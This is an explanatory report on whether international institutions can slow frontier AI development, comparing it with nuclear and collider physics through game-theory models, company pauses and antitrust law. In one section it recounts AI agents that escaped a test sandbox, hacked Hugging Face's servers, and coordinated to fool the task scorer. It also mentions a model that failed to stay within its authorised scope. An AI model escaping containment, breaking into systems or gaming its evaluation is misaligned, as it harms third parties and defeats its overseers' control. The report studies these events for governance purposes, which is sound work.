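# Global governance of frontier AI and of high-risk physics: can international institutions put safety before speed?

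## What is being compared, and what would it mean to put safety before speed?

Global governance is the set of agreements, organisations and shared rules that states use to deal with problems none of them can handle alone. States have built parts of it for nuclear material, chemical weapons, civil aviation and the ozone layer. Whether they can build something similar for artificial intelligence is now under political debate, and much of the difficulty is timing. A technology that could harm everyone gives everyone a reason to go slowly, but whoever slows down first may lose ground to a rival. A developer or government that fears this may cut safety work or skip a delay it would otherwise accept, behaviour usually called racing.

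Physics has the longest record to learn from. Physicists have had to decide whether to run experiments that could, on some theories, destroy the Earth, and since 1945 governments have had to deal with nuclear bombs that can each destroy a city. Two other useful comparisons are the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, only the first of which has inspectors.

### Frontier AI and its compute

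Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. The term has no fixed threshold, because a model at the frontier this year will be ordinary by next year. Lawmakers who need a threshold often set it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk".

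What the work consumes is compute, the processing power that trains and runs the models. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, one unit being the power of a single H100, a data-centre chip that the American company Nvidia brought out in 2022. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes estimates of who uses how much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has these figures for five leading developers, all of them American or under American ownership, at the end of 2025:

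| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's total had grown about seventeenfold in two years, but the five together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest runs advertising feeds, smaller developers' models, and image and biology software, among other things. The developers also don't own all the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and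 Oracle together own 71% of the world total. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A regulator would have only a few companies to deal with at each stage, though they would be different companies.

A widely circulated set of round numbers puts the shares by country at about 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the European Union. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the diplomacy platform AI Safety Connect, used it in September 2026 in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. The first two figures probably come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey that found the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance in March 2025 and China about 15%. The European figure is harder to trace. A chart from the bank MUFG, *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), gives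 "< 5%" but lists only Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve as sources, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who also use Epoch AI data, caution that the Chinese numbers cover only verified systems and are a lower bound.

Newer estimates shift the picture somewhat, and they differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* measures ownership and puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median equal to roughly a third of all Chinese compute. Chinese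 developers also rent machines abroad, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these supplied about a fifth of the country's compute by November 2026.

China's share of compute is 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether one counts owners, deliveries or buildings. On the two measures that cover both countries, the United States and China together have between 80% and 90%. An agreement that excluded either country would not cover one of the two largest holders of compute.

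### Two senses of high-risk physics

The phrase "high-risk physics" covers two different things. One is experiments whose catastrophic outcomes are hypothetical. Particle colliders smash matter together at energies that people had not produced before, and some critics have worried that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert the ordinary matter it touches into more of itself. Gertler, in *Existential risks from fundamental physics research*, treats such an accident as extremely unlikely if physicists' models are right. But physicists run these experiments partly to find out where their models fail, so a calculation that assumes the models are right cannot settle the question on its own.

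The other sense is nuclear technology, where the harm is on record. Two bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and a reactor accident at Chernobyl spread radioactive fallout over much of Europe in 1986. The dispute is over who may hold nuclear material, for what purpose, and who may inspect it. It is hard to settle because the same enrichment plant can produce uranium for power station fuel or for a weapon.

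Colliders and nuclear weapons pose different problems for an institution. With a collider, a few laboratories want to go ahead, hardly anyone gains by cheating, and the decision depends on whether the safety argument is good enough. With nuclear weapons, the physics is settled and states have strong reasons to cheat.

Frontier AI has already caused some harm on a small scale, but the catastrophe that most alarms people is a forecast. The Korea Times article starts from an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI research, who put the chance that advanced AI ends humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. His estimate is one expert's judgement rather than the result of a tested model like those physicists can apply to a collider, and other scientists disagree about the size of the risk.

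AI also differs from both in ways that should limit the comparison. Governments built the first bombs and public money pays for the large colliders, whereas private companies build frontier AI. A trained model is a file, so unlike uranium it can be copied. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that open models, which anyone can download, are widely thought to be three to six months behind closed ones. A rule that held back only the leading developers would therefore gain about three to six months.

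The comparison is still worth making for two reasons. First, the harm crosses borders in all of these cases. A reactor exposes its neighbours, and a collider everyone on Earth, to a risk that somebody else chose to run. Second, the people best able to judge the danger tend to work for, or alongside, the people who want to proceed. Events in the summer of 2026 showed the effects of both in AI.

### The Hugging Face incident

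In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It runs such tests on isolated computers that are supposed to have no internet access, and it had reduced the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models exploited flaws in the company's own research infrastructure and reached the internet. From July 11, with no human directing them to, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they ran code on dozens of servers and took a limited amount of private data.

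The models were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. Agents (copies of a model that act by themselves over many steps) got stuck on these tasks and began to look outside for answers, or for ways to fool the program that scored them. They shared what they found on a message board improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counts about 1,200 agents on the board between July 7 and July 13, of which 700 joined the attack. One agent noted in its reasoning that the intrusion was arguably unauthorised, then weighed that against reaching its goal. The effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scoring program did not run the check they were trying to defeat.

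OpenAI had chances to stop this but "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One of its teams saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on July 5 did not grasp what it meant, and testing resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm on July 19. The company connected the two events the next day and went public on July 21.

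OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It gave people who feared a loss of control over AI a documented case with a named victim. Industry acted to protect its position. Within days, Perrigo writes, many of the largest companies had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open models. By September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was arguing in public that industry and government should pace frontier development. Governments took up the matter too.

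After the breach, OpenAI asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only for July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The groups took no payment and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, which Greenblatt, who wrote up the findings for Redwood, calls an excellent precedent. He also says they did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, or whether the planned repairs were adequate, because their agreement with OpenAI put those questions out of scope. OpenAI therefore helped set the scope of an inquiry into its own conduct, although the groups reached their conclusions independently.

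### How a rule binds a state

The third similarity is that no world government exists to settle such matters. The closest is the United Nations Security Council, whose decisions can bind every member state. But any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto a decision. In practice, a rule binds either country only if that country agrees to it.

The strongest form of agreement is a treaty, a written promise between states that is binding under international law. A treaty obliges only the states that join it, and those states must pass and enforce domestic laws to make a company such as OpenAI comply. Many treaties also allow states to withdraw. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, may leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.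 If a state violates a treaty without withdrawing, the other parties can protest, retaliate, or sue in a court whose authority that state has accepted.

Treaties can start weak and become stronger. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer established only common definitions and a forum for comparing data, with no binding limits on any chemical. Weeks later researchers reported the hole in the ozone layer, and within about two years governments had agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Miailhe takes this as a model for AI. The analogy holds only if the evidence arrives early and persuades everyone, and if the harm is slow enough to leave two years for negotiation.

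An international organisation is a standing body with its own staff and budget, usually created by treaty. Its founding states define its powers in writing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can send inspectors to count nuclear material and report violations to the UN Security Council, but it has no force of its own to stop them.

A standard is a technical document that specifies how to build, measure or test something. It is binding only when a law, a contract or an insurer requires compliance. Standards also make other rules workable, because states cannot enforce a limit if each measures it differently. Frontier AI lacks such a common measure. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which extra precautions are meant to apply. But according to the Korea Times piece, each company sets its own threshold,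 and some have moved theirs under competitive pressure.

Those thresholds are voluntary commitments, public promises without legal force. States make them too. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed, without a treaty or inspectors, that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. Such promises are quick to make, and they can include parties that would never sign anything binding. The main penalty for breaking one is embarrassment, which may not deter a party whose rival is ahead.

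### Four tests

Putting safety before speed means, in practice, that someone who wants to go ahead and is able to has to wait. Many institutions favour safety in their founding documents. Four tests help to show which of them can get someone to wait.

Does the institution bind the leading actors, meaning the states and developers that could reach the dangerous capability first? For frontier AI, these include at least the United States, China and the companies in the table above. An agreement that leaves them out may produce useful standards, but it cannot slow frontier development. An agreement that binds only the more careful leaders may let the others overtake them.

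Verification, the process by which one party gains confidence that another is keeping an agreement, consists mostly of detecting violations. Estimates of chip smuggling show some of the difficulty for AI, since the top of the range is more than five times the bottom. The Hugging Face case does too, because OpenAI owned the records and still took eight days from the start of the intrusion to notice that something was wrong. A foreign inspector would have less access and might face a host with something to hide.

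The third test is whether an institution has the power to refuse, meaning the authority to delay or forbid an activity that its own members or sponsors want to carry out. An institution that can see a violation may still be unable to act on it. Giving advice or publishing a critical report does not count. METR and Redwood could describe what the agents had done, but their agreement with OpenAI gave them no authority over what the company did next.

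The last question is whether the institution has ever used that power to its members' disadvantage. Formal authority may not hold when the stakes rise, so a refusal that lost somebody money, prestige or military advantage is much better evidence. The loss has to result from the institution's decision. OpenAI's delay of some of its largest training runs after the July incident was surely expensive, but it doesn't count because the company imposed the delay on itself and could lift it when it chose. An institution that has never refused anything may be timid, or it may not yet have received a proposal that deserved refusal. Telling which is true requires looking at the proposals it received and who was present when it considered them.

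## Why do developers and states race even when they fear the result?

Institutions need the power to refuse a technology because people who fear it may build it anyway. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, he described a race in which "even developers genuinely worried about the technology fear slowing down" because a rival company or country could forge ahead. In July, more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies had signed a letter urging Washington to regulate AI and slow its advance, as The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* recalls. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can explain when it makes sense to ask a government to slow down one's own company, even though the company could slow down without help.

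### Two payoff tables

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to wait for safety work or to race. In the tables, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, on an invented scale where higher is better. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 0 | 10, 10 |

If B waits, A gets 30 by waiting and 40 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by waiting and 10 by racing. A gets 10 more by racing either way, so A races, and B does too for the same reason. They end up with 10 each, when they could have had 30 each by waiting. Even a sincere promise from B to wait wouldn't help, because A would still get more by racing if it were certain that B would wait.

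Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough to the racer that it is worth only 20. The game becomes a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can bring down a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare:

| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 30, 30 | 0, 20 |
| **A races** | 20, 0 | 10, 10 |

A does best by waiting if B waits, but still does best by racing if B races. Mutual waiting and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. If A thinks B will wait with probability q, waiting is worth 30q on average and racing is worth 20q + 10(1 − q), so waiting is better when q is above one half. Here, a credible sign that B will probably wait is enough to persuade A to wait, without any threat of punishment.

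Which table better describes AI depends largely on how dangerous the race is to the racers themselves. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment, from a full pause to a maximum. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background. When the leading firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

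In their model, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g is the speed of safety work as a fraction of the top development speed. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a summary measure of the disaster risk of an all-out race. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can, and racing regardless of the danger is no longer an equilibrium. Between those values both patterns are stable, as in the stag hunt. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh consider a hazard of 0.9 and a leader whose rival is certain to keep racing. That leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profits if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races at once, so it races for a gain of under 2%.

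Faster safety research makes the technology safer and, by lowering both cutoffs, also makes restraint easier. But the model assumes that both firms know the size of the hazard and agree on it. A developer that fears catastrophe may be willing to hold back if its rival does, as in a stag hunt. If the rival thinks the danger is small, however, it is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race even if it is sure that the developer will hold back.

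### The winner's safety level

Teams in a race can usually skip some precautions and keep others. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so every precaution slows the team down. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk of disaster therefore depends only on the winner's safety level.

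A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 start at full safety, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If Team A cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, which is 1 at full safety, so A gains 0.01. But A would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds a 0.01 risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so A makes the cut. B reasons the same way, and both keep cutting until the gain of 0.01 × s has fallen to 0.005, which happens when safety reaches s = 0.5. At that level, half of all such races end in disaster, and each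 team's expected payoff has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25.

At an enmity of 0.5, a team would gain only 0.005 from the first cut in safety, no more than it would lose, so neither team would start cutting. With n teams, safety settles at µ/(en), capped at 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

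| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team wins and sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The winner therefore takes fewer precautions when the race is close. More teams usually raise the risk too. At enmity 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 50% to 80% when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, and from 67% to 83% when they know either their own or everyone's. But more teams can lower the risk when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk falls from 3%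 with two teams to 1.3% with five, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

Enmity is the easiest of these factors to change. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it through joint projects and shared discoveries. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies their model to a scheme for sharing the winner's gains, which would leave the losers better off.

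The finding about knowledge does not necessarily count against inspection, because teams in this model choose only once, have no agreement and cannot respond to what they see. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms react over time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. Seeing a rival close behind gives a team reason to hurry if nothing binds either side, but two sides that have made an agreement need that same information to hold each other to it.

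In a more recent paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models how much competition speeds up development. He assumes that three developers at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. Those figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he uses them as a scenario rather than an estimate. Under a common rule set to maximise the developers' joint payoff, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. Each racing developer counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. It will accept another month of delay only if that month cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083, whereas a cut of 0.0025 is enough to justify the delay under the common rule.

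Gan attributes most of the difference to competition for commercial leadership, but he set the strength of that competition to match the racing speed he had assumed, so his assumption partly determines the size of the effect. His account of pledges depends less on those numbers. If all three promised to keep to the common pace, each would gain by breaking the promise, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

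### When cheating does not pay

An agreement can change the payoffs by attaching a loss to cheating. Let G be the gain from cheating, L the loss if caught, and p the probability of detection. A cheater gets G for certain and loses L with probability p, so on average cheating is worth G − pL more than compliance. It does not pay if

G < p × L, or equivalently p > G/L.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, a side that races while its partner waits gains 10. If it loses 40 when caught, the chance of detection must exceed 10/40, or 25%, to deter cheating. At 20% the cheater still comes out ahead by 2 on average, and at 30% it falls behind by 2. If being caught also wipes out the gain, cheating is deterred when (1 − p)G < pL, where p is the chance of detection, G is the gain and L is the loss. Any chance above 20% is then enough.

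The other side can impose the loss itself by going back to racing. In the table, the cheater then loses 20 a round, which adds up to 40 after two rounds. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can keep both firms at a safe pace without an outside enforcer, provided that both do better at that pace than when both race.

One way the condition can fail is if the gain is larger than the loss. No inspector is then good enough. With a gain of 50 and a loss of 40, the probability of detection would have to be 125%. A government would believe it was in this position if it expected superintelligence to put it beyond punishment. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

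Detection can also come too late. Developers use AI systems internally before releasing them, so rivals may notice an advance only after a delay. Fudenberg and Koh add this delay to their model. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing continues only if the delay is shorter than a critical length, because a longer one lets the cheater build too large a lead before its rival can respond. At high levels, the danger itself deters cheating and the delay no longer matters.

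### Conduct in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the old version, it had promised to halt development if safeguards were inadequate. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to the rule Armstrong and colleagues derived for a race in which every team can see the others' progress, where the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The change shows that an unconditional promise may do little to bind a company that can rewrite it.

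Official American refusals to slow down fit the theory less well. President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 22 that he would not stifle AI, according to The Indian Express. Common Dreams quotes him as writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and attributes his position largely to the stock market and fear of an economic downturn. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that he has also called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His administration does cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, but a leader who thinks the danger is invented isn't racing in spite of fear, and he might not stop even if he were assured that China would too.

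Several developers did slow down on their own. By August, the commentator Siegler (2026) thought the frontier had "sort of paused". In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, he compared this to the yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers may not overtake, but conceded that AI had no comparable formal agreement.

Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused training of its powerful models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that smaller training continued and that the new monitoring added about 20% to the compute the monitored models used. In September another research model got onto the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable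 models and resumed on October 1. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI says this pause lasted eleven days. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that OpenAI later described the competitive disadvantage as real.

The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for public release in October, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI filled the gap within weeks, releasing the newer models Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late November (thezvi, *AI #196*). A developer will evidently give up a product it cannot control, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But OpenAI had selfish reasons to stop, because when agents break into other companies' systems, the victims can complain and sue the agents'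 owner.

Anthropic's restraint is a harder test because no accident forced it. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead by doing so. Anthropic had also loosened its pledge in February. By late October it had decided to postpone pre-training of its next model, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei announced this delay on November 30 and said it would last six weeks or more, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the decision, that more than 100 employees were moving to safety and security work, and that smaller research continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security was unsatisfactory in January.

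The software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The blog does believe the company moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October 26 stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's gains relative to competitors. In June, Anthropic had offered to slow down if every rival did the same, as a player in a stag hunt would. Tech Trenches dismissed the pledge on the grounds that at least one rival would never agree.

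The pauses rule out the bleakest version of the theory, in which nobody slows down until everyone does. But they lasted eleven days, two weeks and six weeks, all shorter than a lead of a few months, and each company decided for itself when it had done enough. No pause in 2026 came close to testing whether a developer would wait after losing its lead. In Gan's model, even a common rule allowing no more than twelve months of delay would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 47%. When one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow only partly or not at all, and the benefit is much smaller.

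### Doubts about the diagnosis

Some people think competition makes AI safer. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, argues that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. The European Union's antitrust chief also says competition reduces risk, according to the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This argument is convincing for faults that buyers can notice, but Hugging Face was a victim of tests that OpenAI ran on its own computers, and no customer could have rejected those tests in advance. Amodei says Anthropic spent years trying to make companies compete on safety, but in September he concluded that this was not enough.

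Harsher critics say the warnings are themselves a competitive move, because the leading companies can afford regulation that might ruin a smaller rival. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, accuses "Silicon Valley incumbents" of trying to shape the rules in their favour. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly looking for a pretext to form a cartel. Anthropic made its November announcement eleven days after its shares began trading. Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7% that morning, though an index change the same day may explain part of the rise.

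The suspicion is reasonable and should affect how such rules are written. For a start, someone other than the incumbents should set the thresholds. But the danger may still be real. A company can be right about a risk and still hope to profit from the rules meant to reduce it, and Coxon gave up his job to say much the same thing as his employer.

The third doubt is that a pause could help the wrong side. If one side would use powerful AI more responsibly than the other, its lead protects everyone, and a pause that lets the other side catch up does harm. Amodei holds this view while also calling for restraint. Tom's Hardware reports that his September essay on pacing the frontier also aimed to slow China and widen the American lead. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives the argument some support, since a larger lead leaves room for more safety. But the argument holds only if the leader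 uses its lead to improve safety rather than to extend the lead. Trying to widen the gap may also increase enmity, which offsets some of the benefit in the same model. Chinese state media did interpret the proposal as a response to Chinese competition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety research.

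### Competition law

American antitrust law may stop developers from slowing down together, even if they want to. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Existing exemptions for cooperative research give only partial protection. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, The Indian Express reports in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

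OpenAI's chief lobbyist said that his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and needed no antitrust waiver. Current and former antitrust officials have mostly agreed, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. They point to a 2014 policy statement that allows competitors to share technical information about cyber threats. That statement does not settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop a model or when to release it. Companies also lack general guidance, because the government withdrew its guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to *The "Safety" Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral.

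Lawyers disagree about whether antitrust law would allow an agreed slowdown. Clubic cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe promote competition and are lawful. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have weakened their legal position by what they have said, because antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He suggests that they should have agreed on safety procedures and let any delay follow from those. Four subscribers have already brought a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions worth less.

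Competition law therefore hinders an agreement on pace far more than an agreement on safety methods, mostly by creating uncertainty. It does not explain why a company won't slow down alone, since doing so breaks no antitrust rule. Congress could remove much of the problem by ordering the delay, because the companies would then be obeying a statute instead of making an agreement with each other. Amodei now says that only law can make everyone comply. An American statute would bind his domestic competitors but not a Chinese developer, and the US government would still have to decide whether to wait without knowing what China would do.

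## How did physicists decide that experiments with a hypothetical risk to the whole Earth were safe?

Real developers don't know how dangerous their race is, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The catastrophe they fear has never happened, so they have no accident statistics. Physicists have been in this position at least three times, before the first atomic bomb test and before two large colliders started operating. Each time, they relied on an argument that the danger was negligible and went ahead.

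### Igniting the atmosphere

In the 1940s physicists at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at extreme temperatures nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nuclei, the reaction could spread around the world. But it would die out if the hot air lost energy faster than fusion supplied it, so the physicists had to compare the two rates.

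Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up the analysis. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, by the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003), recounts that they concluded it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to sustain itself, and that a reaction consuming the whole atmosphere was even less likely. They thought reactions in clouds of steam from the oceans were less dangerous still. Their margin of safety was the gap between energy lost and energy gained. They gave no probability of disaster and no result from which one could be calculated. They admitted that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than they had modelled, and called for further work because they had no satisfactory experiments to rely on.

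A popular story about the decision comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who in 1959 reported an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. According to Buck, Compton had decided to stop the tests if the chance of catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and the calculation came out slightly lower. Kent could not see how any calculation had produced such a figure, so in 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, who had played a central part in the theoretical work. Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large". Kent still thinks Compton said it, because Compton never corrected Buck's account. Compton may therefore have had a private limit, but there is no good evidence that the project had agreed on one.

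### Three disaster scenarios

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. That July the physicist Frank Wilczek, writing in *Scientific American*, compared strangelets to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Newspapers soon asked whether the machine could destroy the Earth. Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possibilities. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Busza, Jaffe and colleagues, 1999) examined three scenarios.

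One feared outcome was a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A ball of mass M and radius R becomes a black hole when 2GM/Rc² reaches 1, where G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. Busza and colleagues put this value at 10⁻²² for a RHIC collision, using assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger.

Another possible danger was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower state, and the change would then spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The reviewers thought this would take far more concentrated energy than RHIC could supply, but admitted that theory alone could not give a firm limit.

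Physicists examined strangelets most carefully. Ordinary nuclei consist of up and down quarks, whereas a strangelet would also contain many strange quarks, which are heavier. A strangelet could be dangerous only if four conditions held: strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to come to rest, a collision between nuclei could make such a lump, and the lump had a negative charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei and sit harmlessly inside a cloud of electrons, but a negative one would attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, estimated that the Earth might end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius.

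Physicists had reasons to doubt each condition. Nobody had found strange matter anywhere, surface effects should make small lumps unstable, and a high-energy collision is unlikely to assemble something fragile. Strange quarks are also heavier than the others, so a strangelet should contain fewer of them, which would make its charge positive. Busza and colleagues thought these arguments alone excluded the danger, since all of them would have to fail at once. But they conceded that physicists could only imperfectly predict complicated objects from the theory of quarks, and they also looked for evidence from nature.

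### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are fast nuclei that travel through space and collide with each other and with planets, moons and stars, sometimes with as much energy as the collisions in a collider. If such collisions could cause a catastrophe, one should already have happened somewhere, and astronomers should be able to see the result. Piet Hut and Martin Rees used this argument against vacuum decay in 1983. Iron nuclei have collided at RHIC's energy roughly 10⁴⁷ times in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while RHIC was to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years.

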